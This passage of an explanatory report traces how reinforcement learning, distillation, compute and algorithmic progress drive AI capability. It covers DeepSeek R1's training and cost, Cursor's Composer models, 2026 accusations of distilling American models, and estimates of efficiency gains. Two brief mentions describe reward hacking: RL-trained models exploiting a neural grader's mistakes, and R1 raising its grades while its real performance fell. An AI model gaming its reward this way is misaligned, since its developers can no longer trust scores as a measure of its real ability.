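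The choice of grader mattered more. The researchers did not use a neural network to grade the reasoning tasks, because a model trained heavily with RL learns to exploit such a grader's mistakes. They also left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically.

R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 training steps. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of many answers to each problem. The model wrote longer answers as training went on, without being asked to. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent, as the model rechecked its work more often.

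The starting score of 15.6% makes the gain look larger than it was, because a base model has not been trained to answer questions. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base and ordinary post-training, scored 39.2%. Compared with that, training in reasoning roughly doubled the score. Memorised problems explain little of the gain, because R1 also far outscored V3 on the 2025 AIME, which took place after the training. R1 solved 75%, o1 80% and V3 22%.

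Guo and colleagues also give evidence on how much of a reasoning model's advantage comes from using more tokens. On a set of 366 competition problems from 2024, R1 solved 61.8% and used an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. Taking the most common of 16 GPT-4o answers to each problem barely improved its score, although the 16 answers together used more tokens than R1 did. GPT-4o has a different base model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of RL, but it supports the view that a model needs RL before it can make good use of a long answer.

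### Why the base model mattered

In DeepSeek's early attempts, a model with 7 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion made no meaningful progress on AIME, and they began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. The method worked on larger models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters.

Under GRPO's formula, a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, which may be one reason the base model mattered. V3-Base could already solve 15.6% of AIME problems, so a group of 16 attempts at problems of that difficulty would contain two or three correct ones on average. DeepSeek could copy o1 quickly because it had already done the pretraining, and a company without a comparable base model could not have gotten the same results from the same recipe.

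### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was good at maths, but its chains of thought were hard to read and mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in four further stages. The table shows the scores after each stage on AIME and on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model.

| Stage | Training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
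| R1-Zero | RL on the base model | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| Dev1 | Base model fine-tuned on a few thousand readable examples | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| Dev2 | RL on reasoning tasks | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| Dev3 | Base model fine-tuned on 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 | RL on reasoning tasks and general requests | 79.8% | 87.6% |

For the first stage, the researchers collected correct solutions from R1-Zero, and human annotators and DeepSeek-V3 rewrote them in a more natural style. The RL that followed included a reward for staying in one language, which slightly reduced performance. The researchers then had the model produce several solutions to each of many problems and kept only the correct ones. This gave them about 600,000 reasoning examples, and they added 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks.

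The last stage used neural networks to grade how helpful and harmless the answers were. DeepSeek used these graders only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because with longer training the model learned to get higher grades while its real performance fell. All four stages together added two points to R1-Zero's AIME score. They mainly taught the model to follow instructions and write answers that people like.

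### What the training cost

Guo and colleagues report 101,000 hours of computation on Nvidia H800 chips for R1-Zero, 5,000 for producing the fine-tuning examples and 41,000 for R1 itself. At a rental price of $2 an hour, these 147,000 hours come to $294,000. DeepSeek had earlier reported 2.66 million hours on the same kind of chip for pretraining V3, or $5.3 million at the same price. The reasoning training cost about one eighteenth as much as the pretraining.

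These figures cover only the final runs, not salaries, failed attempts or the earlier experiments on smaller models. Still, they suggest that Epoch AI's estimate for R1's added training, nearly a fifth of V3's pretraining compute, was too high, since the share was 5.5% by chip hours.

A company that already had a good base model could therefore cheaply reproduce the method behind OpenAI's largest jump. The RL account of capability jumps predicts this if RL uses little compute.

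### How distillation works

DeepSeek also tested distillation, a way for others to copy R1 without doing any RL. A weaker model (the student) learns to predict each token written by a stronger one (the teacher). When the teacher is a reasoning model, its text includes the whole chain of thought, so the student is trained on every step of a good solution instead of having to find one by trial and error, as in RL.

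Guo and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight base model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained one copy with RL for more than 10,000 steps. They fine-tuned another on the 800,000 examples they had prepared for R1, without any RL.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B after RL | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
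| Qwen 32B distilled from R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

The distilled copy scored higher than the RL-trained copy on every test. Distillation closed 78% of the gap between the RL-trained copy and R1 on AIME and 66% on the programming test LiveCodeBench, but only 43% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Distillation also took little compute. The examples average 5,355 tokens, so the whole set has about 4.3 billion tokens. By the usual formula, training a 32-billion-parameter model on three passes through the set takes about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute used to pretrain V3. This estimate excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

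Even a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters beat GPT-4o on AIME, 28.9% to 9.3%, but it lost on GPQA Diamond, 33.8% to 49.9%. A small student model can learn its teacher's way of working through a maths problem far more easily than it can learn the teacher's store of knowledge.

### Did DeepSeek distil OpenAI's models?

Some American critics believe that R1 was itself a product of distillation. In written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Mahmood (2026) called R1 the result of the "first highly publicized distillation attack". As evidence, Mahmood cited DeepSeek's own description of using external data.

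Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some web pages in V3's pretraining data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from those models indirectly. They say they did not deliberately add such material in the final phase of pretraining, and that all the data in that phase came from ordinary web crawling.

They also applied RL to Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, a month before o1-preview, so its training data could not have included any of o1's output. After about 10,000 steps of RL, it solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME, while the version with ordinary post-training solved 7.9%. RL can therefore produce this kind of gain without a reasoning model to copy. The gain was much smaller than R1's, though, and the experiment can't show how much OpenAI's text contributed to V3. Direct copying probably doesn't explain most of R1's gain, since OpenAI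 kept o1's full reasoning hidden and the published recipe worked on other base models.

### Cursor's Composer models

Other developers soon took up DeepSeek's methods. *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Scientific American, 2025) quotes a researcher who called R1 "quite influential" and thought it might have inspired almost all of that year's work on RL for language models. By 2026, a company could use RL to build a competitive product without a frontier laboratory's pretraining budget.

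Cursor, an American company that sells a code editor with AI agents, is the best-documented example. It used RL to specialise its first Composer, a mixture-of-experts model, in software engineering. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (Cursor, February 2026) reports that Cursor built the next version from the same pretrained model and scaled RL 20 times further, so that post-training used more compute than pretraining had. On Cursor's internal benchmark of real coding problems, the new model soon passed the old one and kept improving as training continued, most of all on difficult tasks. It scored 47.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a public test of work at a computer's command line, according to Digital Applied's *Cursor Composer 1.5* (2026).

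This is close to a controlled test, because the pretrained model did not change. It confirms that more RL can keep improving a model well beyond the amount DeepSeek used. But Composer 1.5 was also a thinking model, and Cursor considers the thinking critical to its intelligence, so the gain again reflects both RL and longer answers. The main evidence comes from Cursor's own benchmark, which measures the kind of work the training targeted.

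Cursor's RL used more compute than its base model's pretraining, whereas DeepSeek's RL for R1 used a small fraction of its pretraining compute. The cost depends on the size of the base model, which Cursor did not disclose. Still, a rival that wants to copy a gain from RL on this scale needs a lot of chips as well as the method.

For Composer 2, Cursor switched its base model to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It continued the model's pretraining on data that emphasised code, then applied RL. Cursor found that a lower pretraining loss reliably led to a better agent after RL, which agrees with DeepSeek's experience that a stronger base makes RL more effective.

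Cursor made Composer 2.5 in the same way, by adding its own training to a model that another company had paid to pretrain. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Composer 2.5 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents and first on a set of hard software engineering problems. It cost $0.50 per million tokens read and $2.50 per million written. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes other prominent American developers that have built products on Chinese open models.

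### The accusations of 2026

Moonshot publishes Kimi's parameters for free, so building on Kimi is legitimate. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models but forbid customers to train competing models on the output. In 2026 both companies accused Chinese developers of breaking this rule on a large scale.

OpenAI sent a memo about DeepSeek to a US House committee on 12 February. OpenAI accused the company of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories' work and of using the results to train R1's successor, according to a Bloomberg report in Taipei Times (2026). The News quotes OpenAI's evidence that DeepSeek employees hid their identity behind third-party services and wrote programs to collect outputs automatically. DeepSeek did not immediately respond.

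Eleven days later, Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three companies had held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms. None of the three had commented publicly when TechInformed reported the story.

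According to Anthropic, DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would produce chains of thought to train on. It also had Claude score answers against a list of criteria, using it as the grader for DeepSeek's own RL. Anthropic also reported that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

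The reported numbers then grew quickly. In June, Anthropic told two US senators that Alibaba had conducted 28.8 million exchanges since April (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*, 2026). In September it put Alibaba's total for May to July at more than 151 million and Moonshot's at more than 23 million (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026). It attributed 12.1 million to DeepSeek over 14 days. The periods differ, so the figures don't reliably rank the companies. Also in September, the FBI and two other US agencies named six Chinese firms in an advisory, and on 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

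China's Ministry of Commerce called the American allegations groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reported that the ministry's spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use and accused Washington of a double standard. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's questions in June, but *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a Chinese company's research institute, who saw the accusation as an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

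The ministry is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic itself calls it legitimate when developers use it on their own models. The dispute is about fraudulent accounts and broken terms of service. Anthropic has published detailed claims about both, and the replies have mostly not addressed the details.

### How much of a lead distillation can close

Anthropic says the rapid progress of the accused companies depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It has a commercial interest in this conclusion and also uses it to argue for restricting chip exports to China. Counts of exchanges cannot establish the claim, because they don't measure how much the resulting models improved.

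In DeepSeek's experiment, training on only 800,000 examples was enough to bring a mid-sized model most of the way to R1's level in mathematics. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic first attributed to DeepSeek are less than a fifth as many, but MiniMax's 13 million are 16 times as many. The comparison is rough because an exchange may be only one step of a longer task.

It also suggests that defences will have trouble stopping the practice altogether. EconoTimes reports Anthropic's early finding that new safeguards cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%. Cutting Alibaba's 151 million exchanges by that much would still leave between 1.5 million and 15 million. The safeguards may have more effect on the quality of the data, since they reduced the reasoning text outsiders could extract to between a tenth and a hundredth of what it was, and DeepSeek's examples were so useful because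 they included full reasoning.

In 2023, Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's Chinese parent company ByteDance, reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). The decision implies that the company expected distillation to save time. We can't work out how much time by comparing ByteDance with its competitors, because they differ in many other ways.

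Passing the leader is harder than catching up. A follower can't start collecting answers from the leader's model until it is available, and by then the leader is usually training the next one. A model trained on those answers also learns little about problems that the leader's model can't solve. Copies may also look better than they are. In an April memo that ASIS International describes, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that distilled products could "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost.

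However, a student model can outperform its teacher. DeepSeek's Dev3 model learned reasoning from Dev2's answers and scored 78.1% on AIME, against Dev2's 74.0%, probably because the researchers had first removed the wrong answers. A follower can also use the leader's model as a grader, as Anthropic believes DeepSeek did. Judging a solution is often easier than finding one, so the follower's model could in principle learn to produce answers that the grader could not have written.

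But that is also reinforcement learning, and the follower has to supply the base model and the chips. Guo and colleagues similarly concluded from their comparison on Qwen that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond the current limits of intelligence may still take stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

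## Statistical estimates from hundreds of models

DeepSeek could isolate the effect of reinforcement learning (RL) because it trained the same base model in different ways. Most releases don't allow this comparison because companies change a model's size, data and methods at once. Several groups of researchers have therefore used records of dozens or hundreds of past models to estimate how much of the improvement came from training compute and how much from algorithmic progress.

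Comparing an older and a newer model that used the same compute isolates algorithmic progress, while comparing a smaller and a larger model built with the same recipe isolates the effect of compute. Few pairs of models match this closely, so researchers usually fit an equation to many models at once. Their estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 3× to 60× per year, partly because they measure different things.

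### A scaling law with a date in it

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, took the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and let each parameter and each token of text count for more in later years:

effective parameters = N × e^(a × years)

effective tokens = D × e^(b × years)

Here "years" is the time since a reference date, and a and b are rates of improvement. A computer searches for the values of a, b and the scaling law's constants that best reproduce the losses of all the models. Compute is proportional to N × D, so the compute needed for a given loss falls by a factor of e^(a + b) each year.

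The researchers had usable data on 231 models from 2012 to 2023, tested on Wikipedia articles or on an older collection of text called Penn Treebank. They compared about 90 versions of the equation by how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of 2.7 a year, which most people round to 3. The version published at the NeurIPS conference has a much wider 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, equivalent to a factor of between 1.5 and 64 a year.

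Ho and colleagues used Shapley values, a technique from game theory, to divide the credit between compute and algorithms. For an older and a newer model, they changed one factor at a time from its old value to its new one and recorded how much the predicted performance improved. They averaged the results over all possible orders, because the effect of a better algorithm can depend on the model's size. Between an early Transformer from 2018 and GPT-3, about 93% of the improvement came from more parameters and more text. Between two older designs from 2012 and 2016, the share was 59%. Overall, the researchers credited 60 to 95% of the gains to compute and 5 to 40% to algorithms.

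If their rate held from 2014 to 2023, better methods were worth a 22,000-fold increase in compute, while actual compute grew about a million-fold. But the researchers did not directly observe a saving of even 10,000-fold, and they warn against taking the extrapolation literally. They also measured only pretraining loss, so the estimate leaves out RL and other post-training.

A more basic difficulty is that nearly all the late models in such a dataset are also large, because the compute used for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). The equation can then fit the data almost equally well whether gains are attributed to the date or to compute.

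The equation also assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good methods. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how this assumption can distort the estimates. Suppose a company with excellent methods beats its rivals using a modest amount of text and stops there, while a weaker company uses far more text to keep up. Extra text then appears to help little, so the equation attributes the improvement to the passing of time.

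There is some evidence that Ho and colleagues overestimate the rate of progress. The exponent β, which describes how much additional text helps, is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in their fit. They calculate the rate of progress by dividing a yearly improvement by β, so an exponent nine times too small would make the growth rate nine times too high. Correcting the exponent would reduce a threefold yearly gain to about 13% a year.

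Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. The bias can also lead to an underestimate, if the companies with the best methods also collect the most text. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated as 93% in the first situation and 16.5% in the second. Anson Ho, the lead researcher of the 2024 paper, concedes in Epoch AI's newsletter that the objection is potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

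### The study of 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, deal with part of Whitfill's objection by letting developers differ. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and used their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, after correcting for lucky guesses. Their equation is

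ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The researchers use log-odds because scores can't go above 100%, so a given increase in compute adds fewer percentage points near the top. The coefficient 0.79 means that ten times more compute multiplies the odds by e^0.79, or 2.2. A model that scored 50% would then score 69%.

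The period term is the average advantage of models released later, regardless of developer. The developer term is a company's lasting advantage over small developers at the same compute and date, which Mertens and colleagues call its "secret sauce". The remainder is specific to one model. Dividing any of these terms by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result gives the equivalent multiple of compute. The period term for July 2024 to March 2025 is 0.69, so the improvement in methods known across the field since the first year of the data was equivalent to using 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5, times as much compute. Measured between the midpoints of the two periods, that is about 3.4 times a year, close to the estimate of Ho and colleagues.

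Compute explains 32% of the variation in performance across all 809 models and 45% among the 122 models from ten major developers. Developer effects account for 14 to 18% in these two samples. Almost half of the variation in the full sample remains unexplained, partly because many models share the same compute figure. Most of the models come from an online leaderboard where 770 entries derive from 211 base models, and the researchers generally assign each derived model its base model's compute. Differences in performance between models with the same base must come from fine-tuning or some other peculiarity.

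Compute efficiency also varies widely among models from the same company. Among the major developers' models, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times more out of their compute than those at the 10th, after adjustment for developer and date.

### Compute at the frontier and below it

Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance differences for the best models. They compared the top model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the top model of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They divided each model's score among the terms of the equation and attributed 77% of Llama's score and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute. They also compared the smallest models from major developers that passed a low threshold of 15%. The table shows how much each term contributed to the change in log-odds, with small rounding errors.

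| Source of the change | Best models: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Small models: Google's Flan UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Progress shared by the field | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own techniques | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, compute alone accounts for more than the whole gain. Below the frontier, Minitron scored slightly higher than Flan UL2 with a fiftieth of the compute. The developers' own techniques contributed about as much to this result as shared progress did. If small developers are included, the reduction in compute is 8,000-fold. Microsoft and Nvidia were the most efficient major developers, getting about 60 times more out of their compute than small developers did.

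Part of this efficiency comes from distillation. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and training the result on the larger model's outputs, and the compute figure leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Mertens and colleagues count the use of teacher models among a developer's own techniques, so their "secret sauce" includes gains from models that had already been trained.

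The result for the frontier depends heavily on how much compute GPT-4.5 used, which OpenAI has not disclosed. Mertens and colleagues took estimates for large closed models from the website LifeArchitect.AI, and they acknowledge that these are very uncertain. They use a figure of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP for GPT-4.5. But Toby Ord estimates that GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, which would be about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. If Ord is right, the study's figure is about 20 times too high.

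With 2 × 10^26 FLOP and the same coefficient, compute contributes 1.9 of the 2.5 points, or about three quarters. Overstating GPT-4.5's compute 20-fold would also account for about 1.0 point of the study's individual-model term of −1.3, which makes the model look unusually inefficient for an OpenAI model.

The researchers repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect.AI estimates and still found compute to be the main cause. The top model in that version was DeepSeek-V3, for which they give 10^25.8 FLOP, 18 times what Epoch AI calculates from DeepSeek's published figures. They probably put all 671 billion parameters into the usual formula instead of the 37 billion active ones, which gives a matching result. By Epoch AI's figure, DeepSeek-V3 used only four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, and compute would explain about a quarter of the improvement between them instead of most of it.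 The same error would explain why DeepSeek, which many people consider unusually efficient, comes out as the least efficient of the ten major developers.

These corrections are rough, because refitting the equation with better data would also change the coefficient. Compute was probably still the largest cause of the improvement from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, but the evidence does not support a figure as precise as 80 to 90%. The study's developer effects for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are also too uncertain to show whether these companies were more efficient than small developers.

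Mertens and colleagues also left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no data on the compute used per answer. These included the models that produced OpenAI's jump in 2024. With the ten models included, frontier progress depended less on training compute, though compute remained the largest factor. The data also end before August 2025, when GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 with less training compute, and before pretraining losses began to fall faster in 2026. The study is therefore best read as an account of ordinary language models before reasoning models became dominant. For those ordinary models, a company with better methods but much less compute could make an excellent small model but not the best model overall.

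### An estimate from the capability index

The team behind *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper that introduced the method of the Epoch Capabilities Index, used its scores to make a separate estimate that includes reasoning models. Ho and colleagues assumed that

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is the benefit of additional compute and b is the quality of a model's methods and data. Models that share a recipe have the same b, so comparing large and small members of a family reveals k. The researchers then calculated b for the other models and measured how fast it rose.

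Only three families had enough data, all versions of Meta's Llama with four models each. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among models at the frontier. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

The estimate of progress depends heavily on which model family is used for k. It is 4× a year with k from Llama 2 and 20× with k from Llama 3.1, because when compute appears to help less, more of the improvement has to be attributed to methods. Across the three families, the plausible range is 1× to 50× a year. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it.

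The estimates also require assuming that k is the same for every developer and at every scale, which rules out scale-dependent improvements. They exclude distilled models because those benefit from compute spent on another model, but developers often don't reveal whether they used distillation.

On this estimate, capability would rise by about 0.3 units a year even if nobody used more compute. The frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year, so methods and data would account for roughly half of that. This is a much larger share than Mertens and colleagues found, and it fits the evidence from o1 and o3 better. But k is so uncertain that the true share could be anywhere from a fifth to nearly all.

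### Catching up and moving the frontier

Catch-up progress concerns capabilities that some model already has. Frontier progress is how much better the leader's next model would be if it used no more compute than the last one. Catch-up can be much faster because a follower can distil the leader's model, use it to generate training data, or benefit from knowing that the goal is achievable.

Catch-up is also easier to observe than frontier progress. A researcher can pick a capability level, note each model that reached it with less compute than any before, and draw a line through the points. Measuring frontier progress directly would require training a model with an old recipe and today's compute, which no company has a reason to do.

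In a 2025 paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, Aaron Scher estimated how quickly the compute needed to reach a given capability level fell. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses models from 2023 to 2025, compute estimates from Epoch AI and capability scores from Artificial Analysis. The median estimate across capability levels was a 16-fold fall per year. An average that gave more weight to the levels Scher trusted most was nearly 60-fold, which means the required compute halved about every two months.

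Two models from Alibaba illustrate such a rate. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B about seven and a half months after the older model's release, with roughly a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to a reduction of about 40-fold a year. However, the newer model reasons at length and uses so many more tokens per answer that it costs users more to run, which offsets some of the saving in training compute.

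One critic objected that the result depends on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, large models whose developers are widely believed to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient training methods. Matching such a model with less compute is easy and is little evidence of how fast anyone could match GPT, Claude or Gemini. For example, Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach one of the capability levels, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less estimated compute. Nobody had improved training methods that much in a week, yet the estimated rate of improvement for that level was 30,000 times a year.

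Scher reran the analysis without both models. The weighted average fell from 57× to 44× a year and the median stayed at 16×, so the critic withdrew the claim that these two models drove the result. The objection that the method is unreliable is harder to answer. Estimates for individual capability levels ranged from 2× to 30,000× a year, and they can become extreme when two models are released close together. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating that fivefold reduction over a year gives 5^12, or about 244 million×.

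Later models may also look more efficient because their developers tuned them to the benchmarks. Scher's overall estimate was 20 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. The critic expected a lower figure but agreed that 3 times was too low for catch-up. The critic's forecast for one capability level implied about 13 times over the following year. Ho's best guess for progress that includes post-training is 10 times a year, with a range of 2 to 50, according to Epoch AI's newsletter.

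| Study | Models | Measure of performance | Fall in compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 231, from 2012 to 2023 | Pretraining loss | 2.7 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Mertens and colleagues | 809, from 2022 to 2025, no reasoning models | MMLU-Pro | About 3.4 times (shared progress only) | Not given |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Frontier models, distilled ones excluded | Capability index | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
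| MIRI | Most efficient models at each level, 2023 to 2025 | Artificial Analysis index | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200 |

### What the rates mean for a follower

Suppose a leader trains a model with 10^26 FLOP and a follower has only a tenth of that, 10^25. If catch-up progress cuts the compute needed to match the leader's model by a factor of 3 each year, the follower can match it after log 10 / log 3 = 2.1 years, or 25 months. At a factor of 30 a year, it takes log 10 / log 30 = 0.68 years, or 8 months.

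The follower's budget usually grows too. If it grows fourfold a year, close to the historical rate for notable models, the budget rises while the compute needed to match the model falls. At the slower rate of progress, the follower catches up with the model after log 10 / log (4 × 3) years, or 11 months. At the faster rate, it takes log 10 / log (4 × 30) years, or 6 months. A tenfold difference in the estimated rate of progress therefore changes the lag by less than a factor of two.

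If the leader's compute also grows fourfold a year, the follower matches each new model after the same delay. A follower with a hundredth of the compute would be twice as far behind, at 22 or 12 months. The calculation assumes that the follower can use everything the field learns. The lag would be longer if the leader kept a method secret, or if a method only worked well at large scale.

### Similar rates, different causes

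In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that several well-known estimates of progress agree on roughly 3 or 4 times a year only by coincidence. He compares the eight-month halving found by Ho and colleagues with two other figures. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that better methods were worth about 4 times more compute a year. A study of prices found that running a model of a given quality becomes about 3 times more efficient each year, after accounting for cheaper hardware.

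Byrnes attributes the eight-month halving mostly to scale-dependent improvements. Suppose the Transformer's advantage over the older design was ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018. If developers had adopted the Transformer in 2018 and then only trained larger models, without inventing anything new, the statistical method would still show a further tenfold gain from algorithms by 2025.

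One reply was that the data include large and small models from the same years, so the method should be able to separate the two effects. It can in principle, but compute and date are so closely correlated that the results are very noisy. Mertens and colleagues checked whether compute became more valuable over time, as it would if improvements depended on scale. Their estimates suggested that it did, but the effect was well within the margin of error. Ho has since accepted in the Epoch AI newsletter that much of the measured progress may come from scaling up a handful of innovations.

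Byrnes suggests that Amodei's figure may involve double counting. If a company buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the usable share of their capacity might drop from 60% to 40%. Engineers who restore it to 60% could fairly claim a 1.5-fold improvement, but anyone who also counts the new chips at full value counts the same gain twice. Byrnes, who has no experience of training language models, presents this as a guess about what Amodei meant. Byrnes attributes the price figure mainly to distillation, since small models improve whenever the large models that teach them do.

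Byrnes concludes that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, better learning algorithms have probably made training less than 10 times more efficient since 2018, or about 30% a year. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to the essay, lists many newer methods whose effect Byrnes might have underestimated. It also notes that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, used about a tenth of the compute that two families of public models from 2023 used to reach the same score on a common-sense test. Byrnes answered that better data could explain this, since DeepMind had about 20 times more text from books. Whatever the cause, the older model was more efficient, which contradicts the assumption that methods improve uniformly over time.

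Byrnes also considers nanochat, a small open-source model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat cost $73. That is a 600-fold reduction in seven years, or a halving every nine months, which is similar to the other rates. Byrnes suggests that the reduction could combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from more efficient use of the chips and 8 from better data. These factors are guesses that multiply to the right total. To check them, someone would have to retrain the old model with one improvement at a time.

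## Experiments that retrain old and new recipes side by side

Researchers can separate causes that are mixed together in historical records by training two models that differ in a single method. Such experiments are expensive, so researchers outside the big companies run them on models far smaller than the ones people use.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT ran the most detailed set of these experiments for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, published in November 2025 and later revised. They wanted to know which inventions account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had inferred from the records for 2012 to 2023.

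### Removing one improvement at a time

The MIT researchers started with a modern Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. They swapped one component for an older alternative, retuned the learning rate, and measured how much compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every version could reach.

| Component | What it does | Newer and older version | Compute saved by the newer version |
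|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range | Before each block, or after it | 1.87 times |
| Optimiser | Decides how to adjust the parameters | AdamW, or plain gradient descent | 1.67 times |
| Position encoding | Marks where each token stands in the text | Rotary, or sinusoidal | 1.44 times |
| Activation function | Transforms each unit's output | SwiGLU, or GeLU | 1.17 times |
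| Learning-rate schedule | Sets how large the adjustments are over time | Three common schedules | Less than 1.05 times |

No single change saved half of the compute, and the changes together saved less than the product of their separate savings. When the researchers reverted four components at once, they measured a 1.33-fold loss of efficiency, whereas multiplying the separate results predicted a 3.55-fold loss. From a pre-Transformer design to the modern model, they measured a 7.9-fold difference in efficiency, against a predicted 21.7-fold. They suspect that an old part works worse in a new model than in the model it was designed for, so swapping it in alone exaggerates the importance of the part it replaces. This is a reason for caution about the breakdown of nanochat's savings in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which multiplies separate guesses.

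Gundlach and colleagues could not test everything, so they took some rough estimates from other people's work: a 2-fold gain from mixture-of-experts designs, 3-fold from better data and 1.6-fold from better ways of dividing text into tokens. Even including these, the total gain is about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

### A gain that grows with compute

Most of the missing factor may come from running the experiments at such a small scale. Before 2017, the leading language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text one token at a time and carry forward a running summary. A Transformer can look back at every earlier token directly. The researchers trained a series of each, with between 1.6 million and about 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the best loss at each amount of training compute C:

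Transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

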